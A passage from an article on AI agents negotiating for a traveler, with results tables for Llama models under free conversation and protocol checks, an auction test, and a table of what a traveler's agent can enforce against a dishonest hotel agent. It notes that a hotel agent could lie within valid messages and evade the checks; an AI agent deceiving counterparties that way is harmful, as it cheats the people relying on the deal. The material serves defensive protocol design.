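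In the main test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. Their joint value is highest, at 400 points, when each agent gets all of its preferred good. An even split of both goods yields 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations, and the last two columns count only those that the software recorded as successful.

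| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average share of optimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
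| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

In free conversation, both models averaged about what an even split would have given them. The protocol helped the larger model noticeably. The checks recovered about a tenth of the smaller model's remaining gap and none of the larger model's, but with 30 negotiations per row, both results could be due to chance. The checks' clearer effect was to make the smaller model's results more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao report the same effect for the larger model, but that difference is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

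In two of the smaller model's three failures in free conversation, the agents had agreed on a division, but the software did not detect it because the word "ACCEPT" was absent or in the wrong place.

The second test was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid matched the item's value in all 30 auctions, and Llama 3.1 8B's in only one. The bidder who valued the item most still always won. That bidder valued it at 90 and the next bidder at 65. The smaller model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, so its errors probably cost it nothing, though they could have if the two values had been closer. A third test, in which three agents divided up tasks, succeeded only once in 24 attempts.

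Both models are small and old, and neither was trying to cheat, so the study measures poor bargaining more than dishonesty. Albayaydh and Zhao also acknowledge that their layer can't detect manipulation in messages that follow the rules. If the hotel's agent falsely claims that another guest is about to take the last room, every field in its offer may still be valid.

### What a protocol can enforce

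A protocol can control the messages and actions that pass through software the traveler trusts. The rest has to come from outside the exchange.

| Dishonest act | What the traveler's side can enforce | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel raises the price after the acceptance | Its software refuses to pay the new amount | Nothing |
| The hotel falsely claims to support only free language | Its agent refuses to continue | Another hotel with better terms |
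| The hotel sends a harmful document | It limits what the reading model and the generated code can do | A reviewer whose signature it trusts |
| The hotel denies having sent the quote | It keeps the signed record | Proof of who holds the signing key |
| The hotel takes the money but has no room | It can insist that an intermediary hold the money until arrival | An intermediary, and someone to settle disputes |

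Current standards provide only part of this. According to *AgentRFC* (2026), an A2A agent may leave its card unsigned, and MCP doesn't require an auditable record. A2A's extension mechanism could carry more rules, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) notes that none of the protocol's four official example extensions deals with governance.

A deposit can make cheating unprofitable even when nobody can prevent it. Suppose the hotel gains $g$ by taking a payment without providing a room, and loses a deposit $D$ with probability $q$ if it does so. Cheating doesn't pay if

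$$qD > g.$$

The deposit has to exceed 600 euros if the stay costs 540 euros and the traveler has a 90 percent chance of being able to prove the fraud. This assumes that the hotel weighs its gains and losses sensibly, which the auction suggests some models don't do exactly.

A deposit also lets the traveler cheat by falsely claiming that the hotel turned them away. The record of messages can't settle that dispute, because it doesn't show what happened at the front desk. An arbitrator or a court has to hear both sides, and a court can make the hotel pay only if the key that signed the quote can be traced to a company the court has power over.
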